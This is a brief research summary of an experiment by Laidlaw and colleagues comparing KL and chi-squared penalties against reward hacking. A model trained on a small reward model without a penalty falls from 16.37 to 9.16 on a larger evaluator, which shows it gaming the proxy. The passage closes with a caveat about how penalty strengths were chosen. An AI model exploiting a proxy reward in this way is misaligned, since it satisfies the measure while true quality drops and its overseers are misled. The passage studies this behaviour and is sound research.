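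Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties by training a language model on a small reward model's scores and evaluating it with a larger one, which stood in for true quality. The original model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Using either penalty made a much larger difference than the choice between them. However, the larger model's scores were used to pick the best of several strengths for each penalty, which a developer with only the small reward model could not have done.
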